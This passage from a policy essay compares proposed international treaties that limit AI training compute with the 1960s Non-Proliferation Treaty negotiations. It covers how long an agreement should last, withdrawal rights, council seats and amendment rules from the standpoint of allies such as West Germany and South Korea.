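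The parallel is much weaker on duration. Nobody can say what a limit of 10^24 operations would mean after 25 years. If methods kept improving threefold a year, that number of operations would then achieve as much as about 850 billion times as many do today. The rate will surely change, but the arithmetic shows that no fixed limit could last that long. Finke's five-year term is already longer than the roughly four years it would take the supervised range to lose its purpose.

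Allies would not necessarily want an AI agreement to expire early. West Germany asked for the Non-Proliferation Treaty to last five or ten years. Its expiry would have freed countries without nuclear weapons from the treaty's limits and changed little for the superpowers. If an AI agreement ended, the United States and China would be free to race again, and most allies would start that race far behind. Allies could well disagree about how long the agreement should last. A country with no hope of leading might prefer a permanent agreement whose limits the parties revised often, while one with ambitious companies, such as France, might want a short term.

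The United States argued against a known exit date because countries would get "eight months pregnant" before it arrived. A modified version of this argument applies to AI. Finke warns that developers could prepare before the agreement expired and lobby governments over its renewal. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, and the quickest plan for one of the largest kind allows 12 months. A company that built before the expiry date would therefore gain four to 12 months on one that waited. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so preparation alone could change who was ahead.

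Removing the end date would help less than it did with nuclear weapons. In 1967 a country starting from nothing needed years to make a bomb, and much of the work was visible. Under the MIRI draft, countries would keep large numbers of chips for permitted uses, and Scher and colleagues concede that a government that flouted the agreement might be able to move quickly. A country with enough chips could be ready at any time, whether or not there was a fixed date to prepare for. Inspectors and limits on chip numbers would do more to prevent a sudden breakout than the wording on duration.

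A right to leave would matter a great deal to allies, and the two proposals treat it differently. Finke chose four months' notice so that members could keep ahead of an outsider that had started to build a large data centre. If no outsider could realistically compete, he would leave out the right to withdraw. Scher and colleagues keep the right, but South Korea or the Netherlands could use it only by giving up or disabling the equipment on which much of its chip industry depends.

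Germany could hardly object to the principle, since it has tried to make leaving the NPT harder. The MIRI clause is far harsher because it also covers what a country has built for itself. It would also affect allies more than the United States or China. Other members could plausibly force a small country to hand over its chips, but it is hard to see who would force either of the two leaders. An ally might therefore ask to be released without penalty if one of them left. Duckwitz had a similar worry in 1968 about an American exit from NATO.

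The demand for extra votes for countries with civil reactors would probably return in AI negotiations as a dispute over seats on the council. Scher and colleagues say that countries with particular leverage over AI could join it, which might let in the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Allies following Italy's approach in 1968 might propose seats for the ten countries with the most computing power. That would revive the argument about whether to count unfinished plants, and it might bring in Gulf states with large data centres while leaving out the Netherlands, which makes the machines used to produce advanced chips. The sister draft avoids counting by using the permanent seats of the UN Security Council. But this would rank Britain and France above Germany, Italy and Japan for reasons unrelated to AI, and status was one of Bonn's deepest grievances in 1967.

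Finke's proposal postpones the same dispute. He wants all parties to agree on the conditions for raising the limit, but suggests that a smaller group's consent could be enough if this is too difficult. Allies would care very much who belonged to that group, since its members would decide when everyone's companies could grow again.

West Germany also won the right not to be bound by amendments it had not ratified. The same rule would be risky in an AI agreement. If better methods made the old limit unsafe and the parties lowered it, a country that refused to ratify could keep training models that everyone else had given up. Scher and colleagues avoid this by letting the technical body change the limits immediately for a period of 30 days, after which the changes need the council's approval. An ally could accept these quick technical changes and still insist on ratifying any amendment that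 created new obligations or abolished a civil exemption.

The MIRI draft already includes the regular reviews that West Germany and Italy had to argue for. They would take place automatically every three years. But the council could ignore the other parties' recommendations, and three years is a long time in a field where the leaders are only months apart.
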